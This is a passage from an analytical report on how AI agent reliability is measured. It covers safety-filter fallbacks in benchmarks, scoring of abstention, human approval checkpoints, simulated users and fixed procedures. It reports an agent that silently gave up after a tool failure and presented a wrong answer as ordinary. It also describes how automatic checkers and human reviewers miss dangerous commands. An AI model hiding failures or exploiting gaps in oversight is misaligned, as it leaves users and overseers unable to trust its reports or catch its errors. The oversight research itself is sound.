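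Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks language models, tested the next version, Fable 5.1, with Anthropic's default fallback switched on. This fallback sends flagged requests to Opus 4.8 or Opus 5. It produced about 4% of the output tokens across the company's Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. Version 4.3 of the index lists "Claude Fable 5.1 (max with fallback)" at 53, level with GPT-6 Astra. "Max" is the reasoning effort. The label does not name the fallback model, although in June the company listed the older Fable 5 "with Opus 4.8 fallback".

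How often the second model takes over depends on the benchmark and on whether sessions, tasks or tokens are counted. For Fable 5, Anthropic put the rate at under 5% of sessions, while Artificial Analysis measured about 8% of tasks across its index, as The Decoder reports. Artificial Analysis also found a rate of 9% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, but in a separate post it reported only 2% on GDPval-AA, a set of office tasks for agents. The 4% for Fable 5.1 is a share of tokens, so it doesn't show that fallbacks have become rarer.

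Whether diversions are counted per request or per run matters a lot for agents, which make many requests per task. If the filter diverts 1% of requests at random and a task takes 50 requests, 39% of runs will include some work by the second model.

Fable 5 scored 53% on Humanity's Last Exam, but it passed 9% of the questions to Opus 4.8, which scored about 46% on its own. If Opus 4.8 did equally well on the questions it received, it earned about 4 of the 53 points. Counting those questions as failures would lower Fable 5's score to about 49%, which would still be the highest.

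The choice of scoring rule can matter far more on other benchmarks. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 fell from 93.18% to 55.56% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, which took it from second place to 94th. If the lower score comes from counting blocked questions as wrong, the filters must have blocked at least about 38% of the questions. A chemist would find such a model nearly useless without a fallback, even if it could have answered the blocked questions correctly.

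The same article breaks down results from Agents' Last Exam, a test of agents, by which model answered. Claude Code with Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks that Fable 5 answered itself and 17.6% of those that the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. The combined rate was 22.0%, which implies that about 15% of tasks were diverted. The two models worked on different tasks, so the gap between 22.8% and 17.6% does not measure the difference between them.

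*Claude's Benchmark Problems* objects that a score without the safeguards describes a version of Fable 5 that the public can't use. That gives customers a good reason to look at the combined score. But the combined score predicts a customer's results only if their requests trigger the filters about as often as the benchmark's tasks do, and a biology laboratory's requests will trigger them much more often than an airline's. A researcher who wants to know what Fable 5 itself can do needs the results on the tasks it answered alone, though these leave out much of biology and chemistry.

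A "with fallback" label can also mean different things for different models. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* notes that Opus 5 has fallbacks too, but that questions about biology, chemistry and the life sciences do not trigger them. Two models with the same label can therefore have answered very different shares of a science benchmark without using a fallback.

Switching models may also make an agent less consistent, depending on whether the same tasks switch every time. Suppose the first model solves every task 90% of the time, the second solves every task 50% of the time, and 20% of runs switch:

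| | Same 20% of tasks always switch | Every task switches in 20% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| pass^3 | 0.61 | 0.55 |

A filter that reads only the user's question will probably treat it the same way each time. But an agent writes different searches and notes in each run, and a filter that reads those may trigger in one run but not the next. A fallback triggered by outages would vary even more. None of the published results for Fable 5 separates runs that switched from runs of the same task that did not, so the size of this effect in practice is unknown.

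Fallbacks also make costs harder to compare. The Decoder reports that customers pay for the rerouted requests, so a cost per task that left them out would be too low. Artificial Analysis includes them in its total for Humanity's Last Exam.

### Scoring an agent that abstains

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks and gets 70 right. An engineer then adds a rule that withholds the agent's answer when it looks doubtful. The rule withholds 25 answers, of which 20 would have been wrong and 5 right. The agent now gives 65 right answers and 10 wrong ones.

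When a rule makes an agent give up on 25 of 100 tasks, the agent's accuracy on the tasks it attempts rises from 70% to 87% (65 of 75), but its success rate over all tasks falls from 70% to 65%. Reporting only one of these figures can make the rule look either excellent or harmful. Accuracy on attempted tasks is especially easy to inflate, since an agent that solves one easy task and abstains on the other 99 scores 100%. It should be reported with coverage, the share of tasks attempted, which is 75% here.

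To combine the two, give each right answer 1 point, each abstention 0, and each wrong answer a penalty of λ points. The original agent scores 70 − 30λ and the cautious one 65 − 10λ:

| Penalty for a wrong answer (λ) | Answers everything | Withholds 25 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 65 |
| 0.25 | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| 1 | 40 | 55 |
| 4 | −50 | 25 |

The cautious agent outscores the original agent whenever the penalty for a wrong answer is more than a quarter of the credit for a right one. With a penalty of 4, the original agent does worse than an agent that never answers, which scores 0.

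The same reasoning gives a rule for a single task. If the chance of being right is p, answering has an expected score of p − (1 − p)λ. This is positive only if

p > λ / (1 + λ)

If the penalty is 1, an agent should therefore answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right. If the penalty is 4, the threshold rises to 80%. The withheld answers in the example were right only 20% of the time, which is why the break-even penalty is 0.25.

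Abstaining usually has a downside, because someone else must do the task or the customer goes without. If we deduct 0.2 points for each abstention, the cautious agent's score drops by 5 and the break-even penalty doubles to 0.5. An airline would have to estimate both the deduction and the penalty before it could say which agent is better, and both would differ between a refund and a seat change.

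The reliability measures described earlier handle abstention badly if the evaluator counts it as failure. An agent that abstained on everything would get a perfect score for outcome consistency, just like one that always fails. Fault robustness, by contrast, penalizes abstention too heavily, because an agent that abstains when a database breaks loses as much as one that invents a booking.

It would be better to record every run as right, wrong or abstained. The evaluator could then see whether an agent with inconsistent results on a task alternates between right answers and abstentions, which is a nuisance, or between right and wrong answers, which is much worse.

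### Do agents know when to give up?

Most of the evidence comes from question answering. AA-Omniscience tests models on factual questions across 42 topics. Its net score adds points for right answers, subtracts points for wrong ones and gives none for abstentions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company also reports a hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, including those where it admitted that it did not know.

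Claude Fable 5.1 got 67.2% of the questions right, the highest accuracy Artificial Analysis had measured, against 65.4% for Fable 5. But its hallucination rate, the share of the remaining questions that it answered wrongly, was also higher, at 72.6% against 63.6%. Fable 5.1 therefore gave wrong answers to 23.8% of all questions, and Fable 5 to 22.0%. Right and wrong answers each rose by 1.8 percentage points, so with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, both models score about 43.

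Fable 5.1 would score higher with a penalty below 1, and Fable 5 with a penalty above 1. In the later version 5.0.1 of its index, Artificial Analysis counts accuracy and the hallucination rate separately, with weights of 10% and 5%. Applied to the same figures, those weights put Fable 5 ahead by about 0.3 index points, a tiny difference that comes entirely from the scoring rule.

The hallucination rate can also rise when a model improves. If a model learns the answers to questions on which it used to abstain, and still gives the same number of wrong answers, its rate rises because the wrong answers are now a larger share of the questions it did not get right. A model with 50 right answers, 20 wrong ones and 30 abstentions has a rate of 40%. With 60 right, 20 wrong and 20 abstentions, the rate is 50%.

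More accurate models are not reliably better at deciding when to abstain. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Opus 4.5 second in both accuracy (43%) and net score (10), with a hallucination rate of 58%. A smaller model, Claude Haiku, had the lowest hallucination rate (26%) but a lower net score than Opus 4.5. Accuracy has risen a lot since then, but in the 2026 figures both Fable models have higher hallucination rates than Opus 4.5 had. Those figures also don't measure Fable alone, because Opus 4.8 answered 9% of Fable 5's questions on this benchmark.

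There is much less evidence about agents that work over many steps. Some benchmarks let them give up. In AA-Briefcase and GDPval-AA, which consist of long office tasks, Artificial Analysis gives the agent a tool for abandoning a task with a brief reason. But the instructions restrict the tool to impossible tasks and add "Do not use it to escape difficulty." An agent that follows them will attempt a task it has a 10% chance of completing, so these benchmarks cannot show whether it would give up sensibly when mistakes have serious consequences.

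AutomationBench-AA, which tests agents on workflows across simulated business software, has a scoring rule that can make stopping early worthwhile. An agent that breaks any of a task's guardrails, for example by changing a record it must not change, gets 0. Otherwise it gets the share of objectives it completed. An agent that has completed three of five objectives without breaking a guardrail has 60%, and completing a fourth would raise this to 80%. If it is sure to complete the fourth, it should continue only if the risk of breaking a guardrail is below 25%. However, an agent that does nothing also gets 0, so the rule gives no credit for declining a task the agent would have ruined.

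Stopping early is only useful if the agent reports that it stopped. In one of the MiroFlow examples, an agent was counting the revisions of a Wikipedia page when a formatting mistake made a tool call fail. The agent treated this as a problem with the data, ended the search and gave 13 as its final answer, when the right answer was 60. It had in effect given up, but a user would have seen an ordinary answer.

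The Princeton dashboard comes closest to measuring whether agents could abstain well. It calculates a risk-coverage score from agents' confidence ratings. The method sorts tasks from most to least confident, calculates the error rate at each level of coverage, and compares those rates with the rates for a random order and a perfect one. Averaged over all coverage levels, the score is 1 for perfect sorting and 0 for sorting no better than chance.

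The earlier example shows this at one level of coverage. Withholding 25 answers at random would leave the error rate at 30%. A perfect rule would withhold 25 wrong answers and leave 5 errors in 75 attempts, or 6.7%. The engineer's rule leaves 13.3%, so it achieves about 71% of the possible improvement over random withholding.

Princeton University leaves this score out of its overall reliability figure, and the March 2026 version of its methodology does not define a separate measure of abstention. The website has since listed abstention among the things it measures, but Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings* covers only confidence. Good abstention depends mainly on discrimination, which has lagged behind calibration in recent models.

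Even a high risk-coverage score would not show that an agent could stop before making a mistake, because the agents in the Princeton study rated their confidence after finishing each task. By then, the refund agent would already have paid, so a rule based on those ratings could flag a doubtful refund for review but not prevent it. To prevent it, the agent would have to recognise its doubt before sending the payment.

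## What does a human checkpoint add to measured reliability?

An airline that can't rely on its agent to recognise a doubtful refund can have a person approve the payment before it goes out. A person can also step in earlier, in a plan review, where the agent lists its intended steps and the person corrects them before work begins. The agent can stop midway to ask a question, such as which of two bookings the customer means. Or a person can take over after the agent has failed and finish the refund by hand.

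An approval step can stop an agent from issuing the wrong refund, but it doesn't by itself produce the right one. A person who corrects the agent's plan or answers its question well can turn a failure into a success by supplying something the agent lacked. When a person takes over the task, the customer gets her money, but the person did the work, not the agent. Approvals and plan reviews happen whenever the scaffold requires them, while questions depend on the model detecting that it needs help.

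Most of the experiments below compare average success with and without help, often from a simulated person. None measures whether a checkpoint makes repeated runs agree more often, so the discussion of that effect relies on arithmetic.

### One agent, three scores

Suppose an agent proposes the right action 80% of the time. A reviewer catches 70% of the wrong actions but also rejects 5% of the right ones. Out of 100 proposed actions, 80 are right, and the reviewer approves 76 and rejects 4. The other 20 are wrong, and the reviewer stops 14 and lets 6 through.

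| | Right and executed | Wrong and executed | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Reviewer only rejects | 76% | 6% | 18% |
| Reviewer also corrects the errors caught | 90% | 6% | 4% |

An evaluator could truthfully report this agent as 76%, 80% or 90% reliable. The 76% figure is for the agent with a human checkpoint, which is much safer than the agent alone because the share of all actions that are wrong and still go through falls from 20% to 6%. The figure is lower only because a stopped action counts as a failure, and the same problem arises when an agent abstains.

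The difference grows with the length of the task. If a task requires ten such actions and errors are independent, the agent carries out at least one wrong action in 89% of runs without the reviewer and 46% with the reviewer.

The reviewer rejects 18% of the actions but has to read all of them, so reporting only the rejection rate leaves out most of the reviewer's work.

### When a reviewer makes results less consistent

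A reviewer who corrects errors raises this agent's average success from 80% to 90%, but the effect on consistency depends on whether the agent makes the same mistakes every time. Suppose each run consists of one action and the reviewer judges it afresh in each run:

| | Success | Outcome consistency | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors strike any task at random, agent alone | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.51 |
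| The same, with reviewer | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Errors always strike the same 20% of tasks, agent alone | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| The same, with reviewer | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.75 |

If the agent's errors are random, a human reviewer improves both average success and the share of tasks that succeed three times in a row. If the agent always fails the same tasks, its results are perfectly repeatable without a reviewer, and adding one makes them less consistent. The reviewer might catch a wrong refund on Monday and miss the identical refund on Tuesday, and might also reject a refund that the agent gets right every time. In this case, average success rises by ten points, while the share of tasks that succeed three times in a row falls by five points.

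Real agents fall between these extremes, and a real reviewer's mistakes are probably not independent either. A reviewer who misunderstands the refund policy will miss the same kind of error every time, which raises the consistency score even though it harms customers.

### Why benchmarks leave the person out

Human reviewers are slow and expensive. Reviewing each of ShellBench's 53,100 runs for two minutes would take one person 1,770 hours, or most of a working year. That person would also get tired and learn the tasks, and so would review later agents differently from earlier ones.

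Evaluators therefore often switch the checkpoints off. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a Microsoft agent that browses the web, handles files, and asks its user to review plans, approve actions and answer questions. For the automated tests, the researchers removed the user, let the agent start without plan approval, and approved every action automatically. In this setup, it completed 82.2% of the tasks in WebVoyager, a benchmark that uses live websites. That is a fair result for the agent on its own, but Microsoft designed the product for people who supervise it.

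Removing the person can also change how a run ends. Claude Code has an "auto mode" in which another model, instead of the user, checks risky actions. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent normally looks for a safer approach when the checker blocks an action. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in total, it stops and asks a person. If nobody is there to ask, the program ends. A benchmark would record this as a failure, even if a one-line reply from a user might have let the agent finish the task.

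### Simulated people

The usual compromise is to have a second language model play the person, as τ-bench does with its simulated customers. These customers add variation of their own. Suppose a simulated customer leaves out the booking number in 20% of runs, and the agent fails only in those runs. The agent's outcome consistency on the task is 0.36, even though it always responds to the same message in the same way. Rabanser and colleagues set the agents' temperature to zero on τ-bench, which removed one source of randomness from the agent, but differences between runs can still come from what the customer writes.

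The choice of simulated person can also change the direction of a result. *From Questions to Decisions*, a benchmark paper from November 2026, tests a planning agent that must get its information from someone else. Replacing the default simulated person with one whose replies better matched the statistics of real people's replies led the agent to produce more optimal final plans, but also raised its average loss. Loss is a penalty score that weighs unworkable plans heavily, so a few of them can outweigh improvements elsewhere.

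This comparison used one model and one random seed, so either change could be due to chance. It also can't show which simulated person gives the more accurate score, because that would require real people answering under the same conditions. With both simulated people, the agent's initial plans were often workable when it received all the notes at the start, but many were unworkable when it had to ask for the information.

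### Help from a simulated user

The Microsoft researchers also tested their agent, which ran on GPT-4o, with simulated users on 162 questions from GAIA. One simulated user ran on a stronger model, o4-mini. The other also ran on GPT-4o but had side information about each question, including a human-written plan for solving it. Both simulated users could comment on the agent's plan, answer its questions, and supply a final answer if the agent gave none.

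| | Solved | Share of tasks in which the agent asked for help |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 30.3% | n/a |
| With the stronger model as user | 42.6% | 4.3% |
| With the informed user | 51.9% | 10% |

The agent's requests for help can account for only part of this gain. It solved 20 more questions with the stronger model than on its own, but it asked for help on only about 7. At least 13 of the extra successes must have come from comments on the plan, answers the simulated user supplied, or chance.

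The informed user supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks, or about 29 of the 162. The agent solved 35 more tasks with this user than alone, so most of the gain could be the user's own answers. The human-written plans often contained the correct answer. The researchers instructed the simulated user not to reveal it and report that it did reveal it in only 6% of tasks, but this figure covers tasks in which the agent gave the final answer. *Magentic-UI* doesn't separate successes by the kind of help, so the takeovers may account for much more of the improvement than the questions do.

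The researchers regard their results as a lower bound on the value of human feedback, because real users can step in whenever they like. That is true of attentive users who know the subject. But a real user rarely has a written solution to the task and may not reply at all, so the test could just as easily overstate what an ordinary user would add.

### Knowing when to ask

Letting an agent ask a human questions helps only if the agent asks them. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested this in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* on 300 tasks, half of them repairs to real software and half SQL database queries. Human annotators removed or obscured three to five pieces of essential information in each task. For example, one query asks for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick".

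The agent has a tool for asking a person. To keep the replies repeatable, Trinh and colleagues used prepared answers instead of letting a model generate them. A fixed open model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, compares each question with a list of the missing pieces. If the question matches one, the tool returns its answer, and otherwise it returns "irrelevant question".

The researchers ran four models in one scaffold, SWE-Agent. These are the pass@3 scores with all the information supplied at the start, and with the question tool instead:

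| Model | Queries, all information | Queries, must ask | Software, all information | Software, must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

The paper's text gives slightly different best scores with the question tool, 38% for queries and 12% for software. With either set of scores, every model succeeded less than half as often when it had to decide for itself what to ask.

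To score the questions themselves, Trinh and colleagues use a measure called Ask-F1. Recall is the share of missing pieces that the agent asks about, and precision is the share of its questions that match a missing piece. Then

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that asks 50 questions to find four of five missing pieces of information has 80% recall but only 8% precision, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%. An agent therefore can't get a high score by asking about everything. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with an Ask-F1 of 57.5% on the database queries. The GPT models rarely asked and started work on their own assumptions. Gemini asked more on the queries, but many of its questions were too broad.

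An agent with fairly good recall still succeeds in few tasks, because it needs every missing piece. Opus 4.6 found 61% of the missing pieces on the queries. If it found each one independently, it would find all four in a typical task only 14% of the time. With three attempts, it would find all four at least once 36% of the time, which is close to its measured pass@3. The same calculation for GPT-5.4 gives less than 1%, but the measured figure is 17.3%, so that model probably asks about everything in some tasks and almost nothing in others.

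The timing of a checkpoint also matters. When Opus 4.6 could read the query tasks but not explore the database, its recall fell from 61% to 11%. Most of the gaps became visible only after the work began, so a checkpoint held only at the start would be too early for questions about them.

Trinh and colleagues chose tasks that models almost never pass without asking a question, so the gap measures how badly agents do when they need to ask, not how often they need to in ordinary work. The tool is also more reliable than a human colleague, who might misunderstand the question or give a wrong answer. The four models are no longer the newest, and models can be trained to ask better questions. When the researchers did this with a 32-billion-parameter model, it also completed more tasks, including tasks of a kind it had not trained on.

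### Plans written by people

Malay, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *EnterpriseOps-Gym*, provide the clearest evidence of what a better plan can do. Their benchmark has 1,150 tasks in simulated business software, and they gave agents human-written plans in three of the hardest areas. The table shows the average success of Claude Sonnet 4.5:

| | Customer service | IT services | Human resources |
|---|---|---|---|
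| Agent without a separate plan | 16.7% | 17.6% | 21.6% |
| Plan written by the same model | 27.4% | 22.2% | 30.4% |
| Plan written by a person | 55.7% | 33.3% | 56.5% |

Models did better when they wrote a plan first, but human plans helped several times as much. Three weaker models gained 14 to 35 points from the human plans. Qwen3-4B, a very small model, rose from 3.8% to 37.2% on customer service, just above the best score any model achieved there without a plan (36.4%).

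These gains are an upper limit on what plan review could add, because the people who wrote the plans had already worked through each task by hand in the same software and explained which company policies apply at each step. A supervisor who glances at an agent's plan and edits a line or two would contribute much less. If writing a full plan takes as long as doing the task, the airline would save no staff time by giving the task to an agent.

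Sonnet 4.5 also failed 44% to 67% of the tasks even with the human plans, because it still had to carry out the steps correctly. A person who approves a good plan therefore still needs to check how the agent carries it out.

Newer models may gain less from human plans because they plan better themselves. The best score on the whole benchmark in the original paper was 37.4%. In a July update, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5 completed 51% of the tasks. Human resources and IT services remained the hardest areas.

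### How people approve actions in practice

The reviewer in the example caught 70% of errors. Real users may catch far fewer, especially when they must approve many small actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. An earlier figure from the company was 93%. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents.

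Even careful reviewers can have a high approval rate. If only one request in a hundred is for a wrong action, a perfect reviewer approves 99%. A rejected plan may also contain no mistakes. In *Magentic-UI*'s study of 12 users, people usually edited the plan to add preferences. Measuring reviewers' attention therefore requires testing them on actions that are known to be wrong.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to measure how often people catch dangerous commands when reviewing permission requests. The testers worked on coding tasks in a practice environment and knew that they were being evaluated, but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session,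 but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

At the testers' detection rate of 13.6%, the reviewer in the example would stop fewer than 3 of the 20 wrong actions and still reject 4 of the 80 right ones. If a stopped action scores zero, like an abstention, the original reviewer raises the score when the penalty for a wrong action is more than about 0.3 times the credit for a right one. At the testers' detection rate, the penalty has to be more than about 1.5 times the credit. Real users reject only 3% of all requests, so they seem to reject fewer right actions than the example assumes. The checkpoint would then block fewer right actions, but it would be no better at catching errors.

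The study's testers had no code of their own to lose, and people may read more carefully when a command could delete their own work. The study also measured only one type of approval, in which a person sees a technical command and must say yes or no. Its results support a product decision by Anthropic, which ran the study and published the results when it made auto mode the default. Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands, but it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

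A person and an automatic checker can also miss the same errors. Auto mode allowed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers rejected 6 of those 116, or 5%, compared with 13.6% of all the commands. Adding this kind of human approval after the automatic check would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Many users stop reading individual requests. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. Its separate study of agent autonomy, as summarised by jc-aiwiki, found that new users automatically approve everything in about 20% of sessions, while people with at least 750 sessions do so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, at a rate of about 9% compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. They seem to move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping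 in when something looks wrong, so fewer approvals do not necessarily mean less supervision.

There is much less independent evidence on over-reliance in agent use. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) observed 12 employees of a large technology company as they checked Magentic-UI's work. The researchers recorded whether the person and the agent together completed each task correctly. Participants could edit the plan or try again as often as they liked, and some changed the plan after the agent gave its final answer. Success in such a study depends on the person's persistence as well as the agent's ability, and 12 people are too few to estimate how often users miss errors.

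### Counting interventions

The intervention rate is the share of runs, or of actions, in which a person steps in. It gives a reader some idea of how much of a success is due to the person, but only if the report defines what the rate counts.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how the company's researchers used coding agents over the past six months. Among successful tasks that would take a person an estimated 4 to 8 hours, over half involved at least one human intervention. If 60% of all tasks of that length succeeded, for example, fewer than 30% succeeded without human intervention.

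Some of the other tasks might have succeeded without intervention, since a researcher may step in to change a preference or speed up work as well as to correct a serious mistake. The figure covers only successful tasks, so it doesn't show how often the agent failed despite intervention. An automated classifier judged the outcomes, and OpenAI left out cases where the classifier was uncertain. If people step in more often on tasks whose outcome is hard to judge, the true rate is higher.

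The same agent can have very different correction rates per action and per run. If a user rejects 3% of permission requests and a task produces 25 of them, at least one rejection occurs in 53% of runs, assuming rejections are independent. A company could report that this agent needs correction on 3% of its requests or on more than half of its tasks.

The rate also depends on how often the scaffold requests approval. Magentic-UI always requests it for some types of action, never for harmless ones such as scrolling, and has another model decide about the rest. If an engineer removes requests about trivial actions, users will reject a larger share of the remaining requests, even though neither the agent nor the users have changed.

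A change in who uses the agent can also change the intervention rate. Anthropic reports that the number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February 2026, and says the wider mix of users may be one reason for a change in how long the agent works without stopping. New users interrupt less often than experienced ones, so an influx of beginners would lower the average intervention rate even if the agent had not improved.

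### Whether the person should count

One view is that the person is part of the system and belongs in the score. An airline cares whether customers get the right refund, and if a supervisor checks every large payment, the 80% that the agent scores alone doesn't measure how often they do. Tests without a person can also reward the wrong behaviour. Trinh and colleagues point out that on most benchmarks, an agent that correctly guesses a missing requirement scores the same as one that would have asked. An agent that asks a sensible question when nobody can answer may score lower than one that guesses.

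Rabanser and colleagues describe human review as a "reliability backstop" and credit it with the wide adoption of coding assistants that are still unreliable. In their example, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful to someone who checks its work but unacceptable without supervision. They argue that agents should be more reliable the more autonomously they act. They do not treat a person's corrections as evidence that the agent itself has become reliable.

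The objection to counting the person is that a good reviewer hides large differences between agents. If p is the chance that the agent is right, success with the correcting reviewer from the example is

0.95p + 0.70(1 − p) = 0.70 + 0.25p

Improving the agent from 50% to 80% would raise the combined score by only 7.5 points, from 82.5% to 90%. An agent that was always wrong would still get 70%, because the reviewer would do 70% of the tasks for it. The combined score also doesn't account for the reviewer's time.

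The objection is decisive when the score is used to compare agents. The combined score is better for predicting how a supervised service will perform, but only if the reviewer in the test resembles the one at work. So far the two differ greatly. Simulated people have had written solutions or prepared answers and always reply, whereas the paid testers missed 86% of clearly dangerous commands. A score obtained with an ideal helper therefore probably overstates what routine approval would add.

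A success rate measured with a supervisor is even less useful for predicting what happens without one. If the airline sees a success rate of 90% and removes the supervisor to save money, the rate drops to 80%, and wrong refunds rise from 6 to 20 in every hundred.

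## Do fixed procedures, self-checks and context management make agents more repeatable?

An airline can also try to make the agent err less often, so a supervisor has fewer mistakes to catch. The scaffold can set the order of the steps, check each result before the agent moves on, or remove old text from the conversation.

A fixed order helps because it leaves the model fewer choices. Suppose the refund agent makes five choices per run and gets each one right 95% of the time. It gets all five right in 77% of runs, which gives an outcome consistency of 0.30. If the scaffold correctly makes three of those choices in advance, success rises to 90% and outcome consistency to 0.65. Early checks stop errors from spreading, for example by catching a wrong booking number before the agent calculates a refund from it. Removing old text leaves less irrelevant material to mislead the model.

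A fixed procedure can also make an agent consistently wrong. If the procedure has no step for a special exemption, the agent will wrongly refuse every customer who has one, and its outcome consistency on that task will be 1, the maximum.

Most experiments on these features measure only average success, but a few also measure how often an agent succeeds repeatedly.

### A fixed procedure for voice agents

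Ray and Barres (2026), in *Tau-Elicitation*, tested voice agents that collect missing information by phone, such as a name, an email address or a medication. There are 200 tasks, and the agent passes only if the value it saves is exactly right. By default, its instructions suggest letter-by-letter checking when it is unsure, but the agent decides when to check. The researchers compared this with a fixed procedure:

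1. Ask for the value.
2. Have the caller spell it, or read it back to them.
3. Ask the caller to confirm it.
4. Correct any mistake.
5. Save the value.

Each agent attempted every task once on a normal call, once on a noisy line and once with frequent interruptions. Pass^3 here is the share of tasks that succeeded on all three calls, so it measures robustness as well as repeatability:

| Voice model | Agent decides when to check | Fixed procedure |
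|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime-2, minimal reasoning | 15.0% | 45.5% |
| GPT-Realtime-2, extra-high reasoning | 20.0% | 38.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 13.5% | about 37% |
| Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 | about 41% | about 54% |

The procedure raised pass^3 by 14 to 31 points and pass@1 on normal calls by 15 to 37 points, but added 21 to 28 seconds to each call. Repeated success rose mainly because the agents succeeded more often in general. When GPT-Realtime-2 with extra-high reasoning passed a task on a normal call, it also passed on both harder calls about 45% of the time without the procedure and about 51% with it.

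Ray and Barres ran the normal calls three times for only one agent, the same GPT configuration with the procedure. Its pass@1 was stable, at 74.5%, 75.5% and 77.0%, but it passed only 51.5% of the tasks all three times, and 43% of the tasks had mixed results. Its outcome consistency was therefore about 0.62. They did not do the same three runs for the agent that decides for itself, so it is unknown whether the procedure raised consistency.

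More reasoning did not reliably help. It raised the GPT model's pass^3 from 15.0% to 20.0% without the procedure, but lowered it from 45.5% to 38.5% with the procedure. Each agent made only one call per task and condition, so part of either change could be chance. A text version of the agent passed all 200 tasks, so the main difficulty seems to be hearing speech correctly rather than reasoning. An agent that has misheard a letter has to ask again, because it can't recover the letter by reasoning for longer.

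When the agents decided for themselves when to check, asking again corrected only 24% to 37% of the errors they checked. They often repeated the same error or invented a replacement. Real callers might benefit less from the procedure, because the simulated callers always spelled accurately and corrected any mistake read back to them.

Errors accumulate when an agent needs several values. With three values per call, the agents got 75% of the values right but completed only 53% of the calls. In a separate comparison on calls with several values, checking each value before asking for the next and retrying the wrong ones raised the completion rate from 64% to 82%. Ray and Barres do not attribute this improvement to either the checks or the retries alone.

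### Procedures enforced by software

The voice agents received their procedure as instructions, which a model can fail to follow, but software can enforce a procedure more strictly. *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems* (Dhage, 2026) describes a scaffold that moves an agent through four steps in a fixed order and allows only one tool at each step. It also checks each tool's output and allows a limited number of retries. Dhage ran two small models 100 times each on two artificial tasks, one about loan losses and one about contract clauses.

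The main measure was the share of runs whose complete record exactly matched the most common record. The first version of the scaffold made this share significantly worse in two of the four cases:

| Task and model | No fixed procedure | Fixed steps | Fixed steps and plan format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, Qwen-2.5-7B | 91% | 93% | 98% |
| Contracts, Qwen-2.5-7B | 79% | 68% | 100% |
| Loans, Gemma-3-27B | 42% | 55% | 100% |
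| Contracts, Gemma-3-27B | 56% | 38% | 100% |

Dhage traced the differences to the plan that the model writes before it starts. One run might call a step "load_document" and another "Load Document", so the runs would not match even if they did the same work. The final version requires the plan in a standard format and records only the standard wording. Much of the improvement therefore comes from changing what the scaffold records, not what the agent does.

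The results themselves were already repeatable. With or without the first version of the scaffold, the agents succeeded in at least 97% of runs in every case, so outcome consistency never fell below 0.88. An auditor who needs identical records might still want the final version. That version used about 15% fewer tokens than the agent without a fixed procedure, but Gemma took over 40% longer with it, probably because it often had to rewrite its plan.

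A procedure helps more when the model can't do the task without one. *LatticeMind* (2026) describes an agent that sets up physics simulations of materials, and tests eight versions of it with different components switched on. Each version attempted 23 cases three times. The model alone passed none. Adding documentation raised the pass rate to 1.4%, and adding a "workflow contract", which constrains how the model sets up a simulation, raised it by another 56.5 points. The full agent passed all three attempts at every case.

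Much of the remaining gain, about 20 points on these cases, came from checking the set-up and repairing it before the simulation started. On a larger, easier set of cases, the agent needed such repairs in 13 of 132 runs. It never needed its other recovery method, which makes a new plan after a simulation fails.

Agents may not need much help with the order of steps on simple tasks. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) reports on 1,140 runs by six models on 19 tasks that involved several tool calls. The agents usually called the same tools in the same order but varied the details of their requests. Only consistency in the choice and order of tools predicted success. Rabanser and colleagues found more variation in order, perhaps because their tasks were longer and could be completed in more ways. When runs diverged, they tended to do so early, which suggests that a scaffold helps most by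 setting the first few steps in advance.

### Tests for the agent to run while it works

*Are Harnesses Worth the Cost?* (Jain, 2026) is one of the few studies to directly compare how consistently agents succeed with and without a set of checks. Coding agents built the same small web service ten times in each condition. All received a detailed description of the service, and half also received specifications, examples and tools that tested their work as they went. Jain accepted a service only if it passed all 178 separate tests, which the agents never saw.

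The cheaper model, GPT-6 Luna, produced an acceptable service in 3 of 10 runs without the additional material and in all 10 runs with it. Outcome consistency rose from 0.16 to 1, and a difference this large would arise by chance about three times in a thousand.

GPT-6 Sol, a stronger model, succeeded in all 10 runs either way. The additional material raised its average cost per run from $0.41 to $2.68 and nearly tripled its run time. Luna with the checks cost $0.27, a third less than Sol without them.

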